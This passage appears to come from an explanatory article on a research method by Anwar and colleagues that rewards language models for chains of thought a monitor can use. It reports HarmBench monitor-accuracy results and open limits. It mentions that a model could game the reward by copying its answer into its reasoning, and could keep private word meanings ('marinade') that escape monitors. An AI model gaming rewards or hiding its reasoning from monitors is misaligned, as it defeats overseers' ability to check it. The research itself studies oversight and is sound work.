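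In this experiment, rewarding longer chains was competitive with the new reward, so some of the benefit may have come from slightly longer chains. Length doesn't explain the results elsewhere. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the new reward shortened a smaller model's chains from an average of 482 tokens to 429. A monitor's balanced accuracy at predicting whether the response would be safe still rose from 64% to 75%, whereas a reward for length lowered it to 59%.

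A model could also earn the reward by copying its answer into its chain of thought. When the researchers deleted these copies, the monitorability scores hardly changed.

The method targets missing information rather than strange wording. If a model already used "marinade" with a consistent private meaning, the word could earn a reward by helping to predict the output, and the constraint on new meanings would not translate it. Anwar and colleagues treat legibility as a separate problem that still needs work. They also haven't established whether the gains survive further training. Extending the method to agents that work through many steps would take a lot of compute, because it has to score each output against several alternative chains.
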